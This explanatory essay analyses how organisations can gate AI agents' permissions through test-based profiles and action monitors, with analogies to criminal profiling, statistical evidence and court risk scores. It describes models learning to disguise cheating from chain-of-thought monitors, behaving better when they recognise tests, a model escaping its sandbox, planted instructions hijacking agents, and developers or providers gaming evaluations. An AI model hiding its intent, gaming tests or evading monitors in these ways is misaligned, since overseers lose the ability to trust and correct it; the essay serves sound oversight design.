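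The buyer could also raise the pass mark. If faking each extra point on a test costs $1,000, no supplier will pay for more than 20 points, so a buyer who wants a true score of 70 can ask for 90. But a supplier whose model really scores 75 must then inflate its score too. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules for some kinds of cost. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method and there probably isn't one.

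The formula assumes that applicants know the rule exactly. Real applicants sometimes waste effort on changes that don't help them, which is a reason to keep test scenarios private.

### Who games which gate?

Suppliers are not the only ones with something to gain:

| | Profile gate | Action gate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains to known tests or reports only the best results | Trains the model until its monitor stops raising alarms |
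| Operator | Claims the permissions of one model while running another | Exempts more and more work from review |
| Third party | Hosts a cheaper model under the advertised name | Plants instructions that make a harmful step look like part of the task |
| Model | Behaves better when it recognises a test | Gives harmless-looking reasons for harmful work |

None of this has to be deliberate. An engineer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on a familiar test may believe the model has improved.

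### Known tests and missing results

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes. When the researchers entered several private versions on the real site, they found that a developer could gain an advantage this way even if the versions were identical.

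The ranking measures quality, but the same trick works on a safety test. Suppose a buyer runs 100 scenarios and accepts a model that fails at most two. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 12% chance of passing. If its developer tests ten versions, all equally risky, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰ ≈ 72%

A buyer who receives only the winning result can't tell that anything is wrong, because every number in it is true. If the winning version were tested on 100 new scenarios, its chance of passing would fall back to 12%.

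Training to a known test is harder to spot, since there may be no discarded results to ask for. Singh and colleagues found that some developers of closed models also received far more data from the Arena than others, and that these conditions led to models that suited the Arena rather than better models in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which quotes this finding, argues that such rankings seem to measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how a model performs over many steps when the outcome matters. An organisation giving an agent permissions needs to know about that performance much more than about persuasiveness.

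A buyer can write new scenarios of the same kind to check whether a model was trained to pass the published ones. If the model fails 1% of the published scenarios and 9% of the new ones, the published result is weak evidence of how it behaves. The new scenarios have to stay private to remain useful, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the buyer's work.

### Another model under the same name

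Even an accurate test result is useless if it belongs to a different model. Many companies use a model through an API, which sends each request to a provider's servers and returns the reply, so they never handle the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run instead of the advertised model, intentionally or not: a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family.

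In the formula, the cost of this kind of faking can be negative, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The provider saves money on every request and keeps the permissions granted to the larger model.

How often this happens is uncertain. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, which flagged 11 because their output differed statistically from the reference model's. These differences are not necessarily fraud, since some providers store a model's weights with less precision to save memory, which can change the output of what is still more or less the same model. When granting permissions, the provider's motive matters less than whether tests of the original model still apply to the version being served.

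Auditors who compare text may also accuse an honest provider of swapping models if the provider adds its own system prompt, because the prompt changes the replies. *AgentProv* instead puts the model in set situations and compares how often it chooses each tool with how often a trusted copy does. This detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models the researchers tried. The method is especially promising for agents because it compares the behaviour that permissions govern.

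A provider that swaps only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the mixture with a single number, ρ, the chance that the substitute answers a given request:

replies received = (1 − ρ) × replies from the named model + ρ × replies from the substitute

If the substitute answers 2% of prompts (ρ = 2%), an auditor who sends 100 prompts has a 13% chance of receiving no replies from it (0.98¹⁰⁰). On average, the auditor will receive two and will have to recognise them among 98 real ones. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that differences between related models can be subtle and easy to obscure, so audits that rely only on output often perform poorly against realistic substitution.

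When few providers cheat, an audit can also produce more false accusations than true ones. *API-TAIL* requires an audit to flag any honest provider at most 10% of the time. At that limit, if 5 of 100 providers cheated and the audit caught all five, it would also flag nine or ten honest ones, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false. A flag could reasonably be grounds for questioning a provider, but not for cancelling its contract. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a company can avoid the problem by running the model itself.

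A developer can similarly hide where a model came from by distilling it from another model and leaving that teacher out of the provenance record. Traits can pass from teacher to student, so the omission could hide a reason to retest, and the developer loses nothing unless someone finds out. *AgentProv* also counts cheap distilled copies among the models that a provider might serve under the original's name.

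### A limit that rewards looking weak

Under the proposal that Pachocki, of OpenAI, made in November 2026, developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The loss is often expressed as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Most tests tempt a developer to make its model look better, but this limit would tempt it to make the model look worse.

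Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of gaming a perplexity limit. An extremely capable model could manage without the letter Z, but giving Z a probability of zero would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions to exist, and think it may be unclear whether some changes count as gaming, such as a new training objective or a different way of dividing text into tokens.

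Kaplan, of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes his argument that changes in training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, so evading the limit would cost almost nothing. By the cost rule, loss is then about as bad as a feature can be, since permission to keep training could be worth billions of dollars.

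Developers could also comply with the limit on loss and put their effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. According to Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan thinks a shift towards reinforcement learning might also make models more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

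Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They point out that a number is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, and that a reasonable third party could amend the standard as problems appeared. They would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. That would make cheating much harder, but it would also require companies to show outsiders their most valuable secrets. Kaplan would track several measures alongside loss, including a model's overall ability after training and its ability to evade monitoring. A company could try to depress those scores too, but it would have to fool several tests at once.

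### Training a model to hide

A monitor checks work as it happens, so gaming it means making harmful work look ordinary. Sometimes this takes no effort, because steps like marking an email as read or issuing a $50 refund are ordinary and harmful only in certain contexts. Training can also teach a model to make harmful work look ordinary, even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose a developer trains a model on coding tasks and gives a reward of 1 for each success. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, while cheating always produces an apparent success. To discourage cheating, the developer has a monitor read the model's reasoning and subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

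| Behaviour | Chance of an alarm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0% | 0.6 |
| Cheating, with the intention written out | 100% | 0 |
| Cheating, with harmless-looking reasoning | 10% | 0.9 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, which here is disguised cheating. Honest work would earn more only if the monitor caught over 40% of the disguised cases. Alarms would become rare whether the model learned to work honestly or to disguise its cheating, so the developer might conclude that the penalty had worked.

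OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a monitor that read models' chains of thought could detect them exploiting loopholes. But penalising the "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and it made the models hide their intent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

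By October 2026, OpenAI was treating this as a design problem for its internal monitoring, and said it aimed to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obscure what they are doing or evade the monitor. Based on the arithmetic above, the basic precaution would be to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. The developer then loses an easy way to discourage misconduct and has to find the cause of each problem some other way.

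Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the training reward may not be enough to prevent gaming. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved or the best at hiding bad behavior. A second monitor that is not used in training or selection would help distinguish the two. If alarms from the first monitor fall but alarms from the second do not, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first.

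### Can profiling increase the harm?

People may respond to a gate by doing more of what it no longer checks, without disguising anything. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Bernard Harcourt bases an argument against criminal profiling on this possibility. The argument depends on elasticity, the percentage by which offending falls when policing rises by 1%. If the profiled group's elasticity is lower than everyone else's, he argues, profiling will probably increase crime overall.

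The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the mechanism in a review of the book. Police have fixed resources, so more attention to a minority means less attention to the majority, whose members then have less reason to fear being caught. Because the majority is larger, a small change in its behaviour can outweigh a big change in the minority's.

Suppose police can make 1,000 checks in a town of 10,000 people. They first spread the checks evenly, then move 400 of them to a group with twice the offending rate:

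| | Profiled group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks, spread evenly | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 (10%) | 400 (5%) | 600 |
| Checks with profiling | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Offenders with profiling | 160 (8%) | 480 (6%) | 640 |

Profiling deters 40 people in the profiled group but emboldens 80 others. A police chief who judged it by arrests would still want more of it, because the checks now catch about 72 offenders instead of 60.

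What decides the result is how many offences one extra check prevents:

offences prevented per check = elasticity × offences ÷ checks

When checks are spread evenly in this example, the elasticities are 0.1 for the profiled group and 0.4 for everyone else, so a check prevents 0.1 offences in the profiled group and 0.2 elsewhere. If the profiled group's elasticity were 0.3, still below 0.4, each check there would prevent 0.3 offences, and moving the 400 checks would reduce the number of offenders to 560. Harcourt's conclusion therefore holds only if the profiled group's elasticity is low enough to offset its higher offending rate.

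Economists who defend profiling reply that statistical prediction is fine if police do it properly. Police who knew the figures in the example would still use group statistics, but they would move checks away from the profiled group because each check prevents more offences elsewhere. The reply is sound in theory, but it requires police to know how each group responds to checks, and they generally don't. Harcourt concedes that nobody has a good idea how these responses, or elasticities, compare, and *Against Prediction* notes that data from police searches on American highways do not measure them.

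The sociologist Peter Moskos, who found the book persuasive as a moral critique, doubts that offenders calculate this way. If police stop more Black drug couriers, he argues, a supplier will probably send more couriers rather than recruit white ones, since many suppliers have no racially mixed pool of recruits. The book's argument therefore shows that profiling could backfire, but not whether it ever has.

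### Who responds to scrutiny of an agent?

An organisation that moves its log reviews from family B to family A takes the same risk as the police. Whether family B then causes more harm depends on who notices the change and can act on it.

Past reviews cannot deter a model whose weights stay fixed if nobody tells it about the reviews. It could still behave differently when its context suggests that someone is watching, and later training could change its behaviour. Developers respond to scrutiny that affects their sales or their right to release a model, so a government's testing programme may influence them even though one customer's log reviews would not.

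Employees probably respond fastest. If agents from family A keep stopping for approval, people in a hurry will give their awkward tasks to family B, and harm involving B will rise even though the model has not changed. Attackers have reason to do the same if they can find out which agents get less attention. Nobody seems to have measured any of these responses. An organisation that tightens the rules for one model should at least watch what happens with the others.

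Harcourt's own remedy was to check people at random. Moskos finds this hard to picture outside airports and traffic patrols, but it is easy to do with agents, because a program can randomly select logs for review. People then can't count on the company to ignore any particular model family.

### The price of a successful deception

A model with a faked profile has every permission that profile grants until someone discovers the deception. Suppose a risky model gets a permission because of false test results and uses it 1,000 times a day, doing harm once in every 1,000 calls. If the company takes 90 days to find out, 90 harmful calls will have gone through.

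An action monitor that missed 17% of the 90 harmful calls would have let about 15 through. If one kind of harmful call, making up 30 of the 90, always looked harmless to the monitor, it would have missed those 30 and about 10 of the rest. That total of about 40 is still less than half of what the faked profile allowed.

The advantage disappears if the harmful calls all follow a pattern the monitor tends to miss. An attacker who knew the pattern would use only that one, and a model trained against the monitor might do much the same. All 90 calls would then pass. Many companies also share a monitor, as they do with Claude Code's auto mode, so one pattern could work against all of them. A false test result can likewise mislead many buyers if they all rely on it.

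Faking a profile takes only one success, before the model does anything, whereas deceiving a monitor takes a success at every harmful step, and each attempt may raise an alarm. If a theft required three separate calls and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each, all three would get through about 0.5% of the time (0.17³). But if the calls followed a pattern that the monitor always misses, they would get through every time.

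Fixing a monitor usually takes less work than recovering from a false profile. When Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more context and left the agents running. A company that discovers a false profile has to withdraw the permission, find another model for the work, and review everything the first model did with that permission.

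## Where do AI agents differ from defendants?

Error rates and base rates work the same way whether a gate screens people or agents. But many people object to judging a defendant by statistics about others, even when the statistics are accurate. That objection is weaker for a model, because much of the evidence about it comes from copies of the same model.

### Two cab companies

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver, Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs when a weaving cab forces her into a parked car. She could not see the cab's colour. The town has two cab companies, and Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs out that night, so there is a 60% chance that Red Cab caused the accident. In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay, and Thomson asks why.

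A higher probability of guilt does not remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, who dies from a single pellet. One of them, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets, so there is a 95% chance that he killed the victim. It still seems wrong to convict him of murder on the pellet count alone.

Thomson suspects that the evidence in these cases seems inadequate to people because it lacks a causal connection to the disputed fact. She suggests that evidence with such a connection is what people mean by individualized evidence. If a witness said the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the report. If Red Cab had held a drunken staff party that evening, the party would help explain the accident. A common cause would also be enough. If a red cab crashed four blocks further on and its driver was drunk, his drunkenness could explain both crashes.

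Such evidence is not necessarily more reliable, and Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be wrong more often than a good statistic. The connection matters because without it a jury that reaches the right verdict has only been lucky. Someone who knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery can be 95% sure that he will lose, but does not know that he will, and should not tell him to throw the tickets away.

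Thomson thinks the distinction between statistical and individualized evidence holds even if, as a common objection has it, all evidence is statistical in the end. A court may believe a witness who reports a red cab because such reports are usually right, but it can use that statistic to judge how likely it is that a red cab caused the report, so it is still looking for a cause. Statistics can even be individualized evidence. If the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

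Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues instead that statistical evidence can be sufficient for a conviction or a finding of liability. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts reject purely statistical evidence in some kinds of case but accept it in lawsuits over toxic substances.

Thomson's distinction fits verdicts better than permissions because a verdict concerns a past act, which may have left traces. Nobody can have witnessed the future acts that a permission covers, so individualized evidence about them has to come from their causes, such as a fault in the model's training. An organisation also doesn't have to prove that a model has done something wrong before refusing it access to a bank account.

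An incident investigation is much more like a trial. Suppose a company finds a database wiped, and 60% of the agents on that server were running model A. If the company always blamed the most likely model, it would blame A for every unexplained incident and the other models for none. The company needs logs that record which agent made each call.

### Fair warning

A defendant's risk score is based on how often similar people in a database reoffended. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) objects to using such scores because a legal system must distribute its burdens fairly, and wrongdoing by some people does not justify placing extra burdens on others who resemble them. The problem can't be that scores are too general, since a tool with enough inputs can tailor its prediction very closely to one person.

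From this Jorgensen derives three conditions for any feature that criminal law uses as a predictor. People must be able to control it. They must also know that the authorities use it, and roughly how, so that they can avoid it. If it imposes burdens people cannot avoid, it must benefit those same people more than it burdens them.

These conditions rule out age, sex, race, neighbourhood, income and education as predictors. A large purchase of ammonium nitrate fertiliser would be a better predictor, because people can avoid making one and publicity would discourage the crime it might lead to. Jorgensen doubts that many uses of prediction in criminal law would meet the conditions. White-collar crime looks the most promising, partly because the people who would face extra scrutiny are mostly well off and would find it little more than a hassle.

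For AI models, the conditions matter to developers and users. A developer can make a model harder to hijack but cannot easily change the model's country of origin, so a gate based on test results gives the developer a fairer chance than one based on origin. The buyer can tell developers what the gate measures without inviting gaming, as long as it keeps the test scenarios private.

### Where the law draws the line

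In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's argument that the COMPAS risk assessment had denied him an individualized sentence, but it limited the use of such scores. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He denied any part in a drive-by shooting that prosecutors linked to the car. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and his history in ruling out probation.

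Under the ruling, judges may use a score to help set the terms of supervision or to divert a low-risk offender from prison. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, and it must not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely in the community. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The court noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with about 10% of scores.

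These limits are hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. The chief justice wrote separately to stress that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. But a judge who relies on a score can usually name other factors that support the same sentence, and an appeal court cannot tell whether the score decided it.

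The European Union drew a similar line in Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The article, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will offend "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The European Commission's *Recital 42* page gives the Act's reasoning, which is that people should be judged on what they actually do and that characteristics such as nationality, debt and type of car are not enough.

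The word "solely" matters here as much as "deciding factor" did in Wisconsin. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system that also uses other information may escape the ban, but the Commission's guidelines require that information to be real, substantial and meaningful. It is still unclear how strictly regulators will apply this. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that enforcement starts in August 2026 and that most member states consulted saw no need yet to change the list of bans because they had so little experience of it.

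Article 5(1)(d) protects natural persons. The guidelines exclude risk assessments of companies unless the assessments target specific individuals, so the article does not stop an organisation from refusing a model because of its developer's nationality. Whether the organisation should adopt a similar rule anyway depends on how much its statistics about a model describe something other than that model.

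### One set of weights, many copies

When a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, they all have the same weights and differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. If one agent wipes a database because of a fault in the weights, the other 999 have the same fault. The weights are a common cause, like the drunk driver who crashes twice in Thomson's cab example, so one copy's conduct is individualized evidence about the others.

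Suppose one model in ten is risky and does harm in 5% of its tasks, while the rest do harm in 0.1%. A company that knows nothing else about a new model should expect harm in about 0.6% of tasks. If the first task ends in harm, the chance that the model is risky rises from 10% to 85%, and the expected rate for every other copy of that model rises to about 4.3%. If the company had instead hired people whose risks were unrelated, one person's misconduct would not have changed its estimate for anyone else.

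Profiles are more useful for AI agents than for defendants because copies of a model share the same weights. Jailing people because someone like them committed a crime would be deeply unjust. But OpenAI was sensible to pause access to a long-running model after it broke out of its sandbox and posted its work on GitHub.

The inference is weaker if the harm came from something the copies do not share. If an agent wiped the database because of a malicious email, the incident is evidence of risk in other agents that read email, but much weaker evidence of risk in copies that only format spreadsheets.

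Shared weights also mean that many agents can fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail each day, and rarely more than 20. If all the agents respond identically to the same misleading file, none will fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will fail on the other day. The average is ten either way. The spread depends on *n*, the number of agents, *p*, the chance that each one fails, and *r*, the correlation between any two of them:

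standard deviation of failures = √[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)]

| Correlation between agents | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the spread ten times as wide. A team that can restore ten folders a day may be unable to keep up when it has to restore hundreds. Using several suppliers reduces the risk only if their models differ, and models with different names may share a base model.

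A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent it checks. In March 2026, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent running on the same model might misread a vague request as permission, and the classifier might then approve the action because it misread the request in the same way.

In criminal justice, this problem affects risk assessment tools but hardly affects defendants. The Dutch probation service used one such tool, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

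### Running the same case again

A judge can release a defendant on a given day only once, but testers can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with Astra and directly measured how often it went after outside targets, whereas COMPAS infers a defendant's risk from the behaviour of similar people.

That answers much of the objection to profiles built on tests, but not to profiles built on the developer's country. Predictions from tests can still be wrong, because a simulation differs from real work and a model may detect that it is in one.

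Repeated runs can also help explain why an agent did what a monitor found. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after reading an email. In a copy of the system, the operator can replay the session 200 times with the email and 200 times without it. If the agent deletes the files in 60 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the operator has good evidence that the email caused the deletions. A court can't run this kind of experiment to find out whether a defendant acted because of a threat.

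Replays can give some idea of what a restricted model would do with the permission it lacks, whereas a court cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Reading an agent's reasons

A court has to infer a defendant's intentions from words and conduct. An operator may be able to read an agent's chain of thought before the agent acts, and a developer can also examine its internal activity. Suppose an agent writes in its chain of thought that a folder belongs to another team, then proposes to delete it. The command looks routine, but a monitor that reads the reasoning has grounds to block this deletion, even if the model has an excellent record.

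Being able to read an agent's written plans mainly strengthens action monitoring. In Thomson's terms, a written plan is like the party at Red Cab because it helps explain the action that follows. The plan is good evidence only if it guides the action, and models may omit their real reasons or learn to hide them. Profiles also benefit somewhat, because testers can look for signs that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

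Few people would accept police reading minds to prevent crime. Reading the reasoning of a company's coding agent raises far fewer objections, though the transcript may contain private information about the people the agent works for.

### New instructions, new conduct

An operator can change an agent's conduct within minutes, as OpenAI's testers did when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on approvals. A profile made before such a change may be badly wrong afterward. This is a strong reason to have an action monitor, which assesses the agent as it is currently set up.

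Attackers can use the same flexibility. A hidden instruction in a web page can make a well-behaved agent harmful halfway through a task without changing the model's profile.

The flexibility also makes it easier to reduce a risk without a ban. A court that considers a defendant dangerous can order treatment or supervision, but these take months and may not work. An operator can add a rule to the prompt, remove a tool and repeat the relevant tests the same afternoon.

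### What is a restricted agent owed?

Most operators think they owe a restricted agent nothing. Some philosophers leave open whether AI systems could have interests that count morally. If they could, it would be unclear whether the right to be treated as an individual belonged to the model or to each running copy, and whether losing a permission would harm either. Even then, denying an agent the power to delete files would be very different from putting a person in jail.

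A ban on every model from one country penalises careful developers and can hurt users. A small firm that built its service on a free model from that country may have to rebuild it on one it can barely afford. By Jorgensen's standard, general gains in security would not justify these burdens, because the people who bear them may get little of the benefit. Jorgensen wrote about the coercive power of the state, and a private buyer has much more freedom to choose its suppliers. But a buyer can often avoid the unfairness at little expense by letting models from any country qualify through the same tests. This does not work for risks that come from the origin itself, such as a government's power to demand data from a developer that hosts the model.

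## How can profiles and action monitoring be combined?

A model that has passed the tests for a permission will still sometimes trigger the monitor. The organisation can then judge the tool call using both the alert and how often this model's calls do harm. To do so, it has to decide how likely harm must be to justify blocking a call.

### How likely does harm have to be?

The cost rule that set a single cutoff for whole sessions also works for single calls. If *p* is the probability that a call is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless call, and C_harm the cost of letting a harmful one run, blocking is worthwhile when

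*p* > C_block/(C_block + C_harm)

The cutoff depends only on how bad the harm is relative to a wrongful block. If the harm is 10 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.1%.

Take the monitor whose alerts were right 2% of the time for a model that does harm in 1 of 10,000 calls, and 17% of the time for a model that does harm in 1 of 1,000. With a cutoff of 9%, the company should let the safer model's flagged calls run and block the riskier model's, so the profile changes the decision. With a cutoff of 0.1%, it should block both. The table adds a third model that does harm in 1 of 100 calls:

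| Share of the model's calls that are harmful | Harm costs 10 times a wrongful block | Harm costs 1,000 times a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Let flagged calls run | Block flagged calls |
| 1 in 1,000 | Block flagged calls | Block flagged calls |
| 1 in 100 | Block flagged calls | Deny the permission |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the cost rule acts as a profile gate: it blocks every call from this model, regardless of the monitor's result. Even among the calls that the monitor clears, about 1 in 580 (0.17%) is harmful, which is above the cutoff.

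Companies will seldom know these costs exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a false alarm only causes a retry that costs 10 cents, $100 of harm is 1,000 times as costly. If a false alarm delays payroll, the ratio may be closer to 10.

### Stopping the first irreversible act

The cost rule is useful only if someone applies it before the call runs, which Kaptein and colleagues point out is not always possible. A company that rents an agent from another firm may receive its logs but have no way to intercept its actions. Reading the logs still helps against gradual harm, since a reviewer who notices the 50th wrongful refund can prevent the next 350. But only a limit set in advance or a monitor that can block actions can stop a single command from wiping the only copy of a database.

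Making an action reversible raises the cutoff for blocking it. Suppose wrongly blocking a deletion costs $20 of an engineer's time and losing the data would cost $20,000. The cutoff is then about 0.1%. If the company keeps a tested backup that takes $200 of work to restore, the cutoff rises to about 9%, and the company can let many more calls through with the same agent and monitor. Backups may be a cheaper way to reduce false alarms than improving the classifier.

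Some actions, such as leaking a password, can't be undone however much a company spends. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve leaks of code or secrets. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add similar rules that hold even when their own users ask for the action. These rules block some legitimate work, but they make the decision independent of the user's consent, which the classifier misread in most of its early misses.

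### Do human reviewers repair the errors?

Many organisations would rather put a doubtful call to a person than let software decide. Suppose asking costs C_ask, and the person stops a share *h* of harmful calls. Asking is better than letting the call run when

*p* × *h* × C_harm > C_ask

A perfect reviewer has an *h* of 1. In the study Anthropic published in August 2026, *h* was 0.136, so harm would have to be more than seven times as likely as with a perfect reviewer before asking was worthwhile.

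The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. It also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. Anthropic's totals, and its counts of the cases where the two disagreed, give this table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
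|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, the testers stopped only 6. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Putting these testers behind the classifier would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

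The testers worked in an artificial test environment and had no project of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command, and approving it never ran anything dangerous. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic, which sells the classifier, does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the study.

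The classifier also had an advantage because the commands were obviously dangerous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the only difference between a forbidden job and a permitted one was often whose job it was. A person who knows which job is theirs might do much better on that test than a classifier that missed 70% of the unauthorised calls it judged. Nobody has yet compared people with a classifier on requests of that kind.

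What people are asked to review also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users probably reject some of those plans because they want a better one, not because they have safety concerns. Even so, reviewing one plan carefully may be a better use of a person's attention than glancing at 50 commands.

### Tired reviewers

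Testers in Anthropic's study stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores how such fatigue would affect a system that refers risky actions to a person.

Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The agent proposed 125 actions, and Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred only the 64% that scored as riskiest, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions now ran without review.

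An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, after 50 harmless actions, a system that referred 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time, while a system that referred 26% still stopped it every time.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue, and the paper includes no human subjects. Anthropic's testers did get worse with repetition, which supports the general idea. But they began at only 17%, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers.

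### What judges did with risk scores

Courts have a longer record of people making decisions with a score in front of them. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits.

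Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of those the tool recommended. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, the study found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety.

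Part of the reason was that judges considered blame, which the score did not measure. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool rated them as risky, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Whether the judges were correcting the tool or undermining it depends on the purpose of sentencing.

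An engineer who approves a flagged change to meet tonight's deadline also has a goal that the monitor does not measure, and the company may or may not share that goal.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes the "override problem" of deciding when a person should follow an algorithm's prediction and when to depart from it. The paper argues against simply maximizing compliance, because although an algorithm can learn from far more cases, a judge may know things about the defendant that are not in the data. For agents, this is an argument for asking people about facts that only they know. It is more useful to ask "Is job abc123 yours?", which draws on the user's knowledge, than "Allow this command?", which mostly annoys them.

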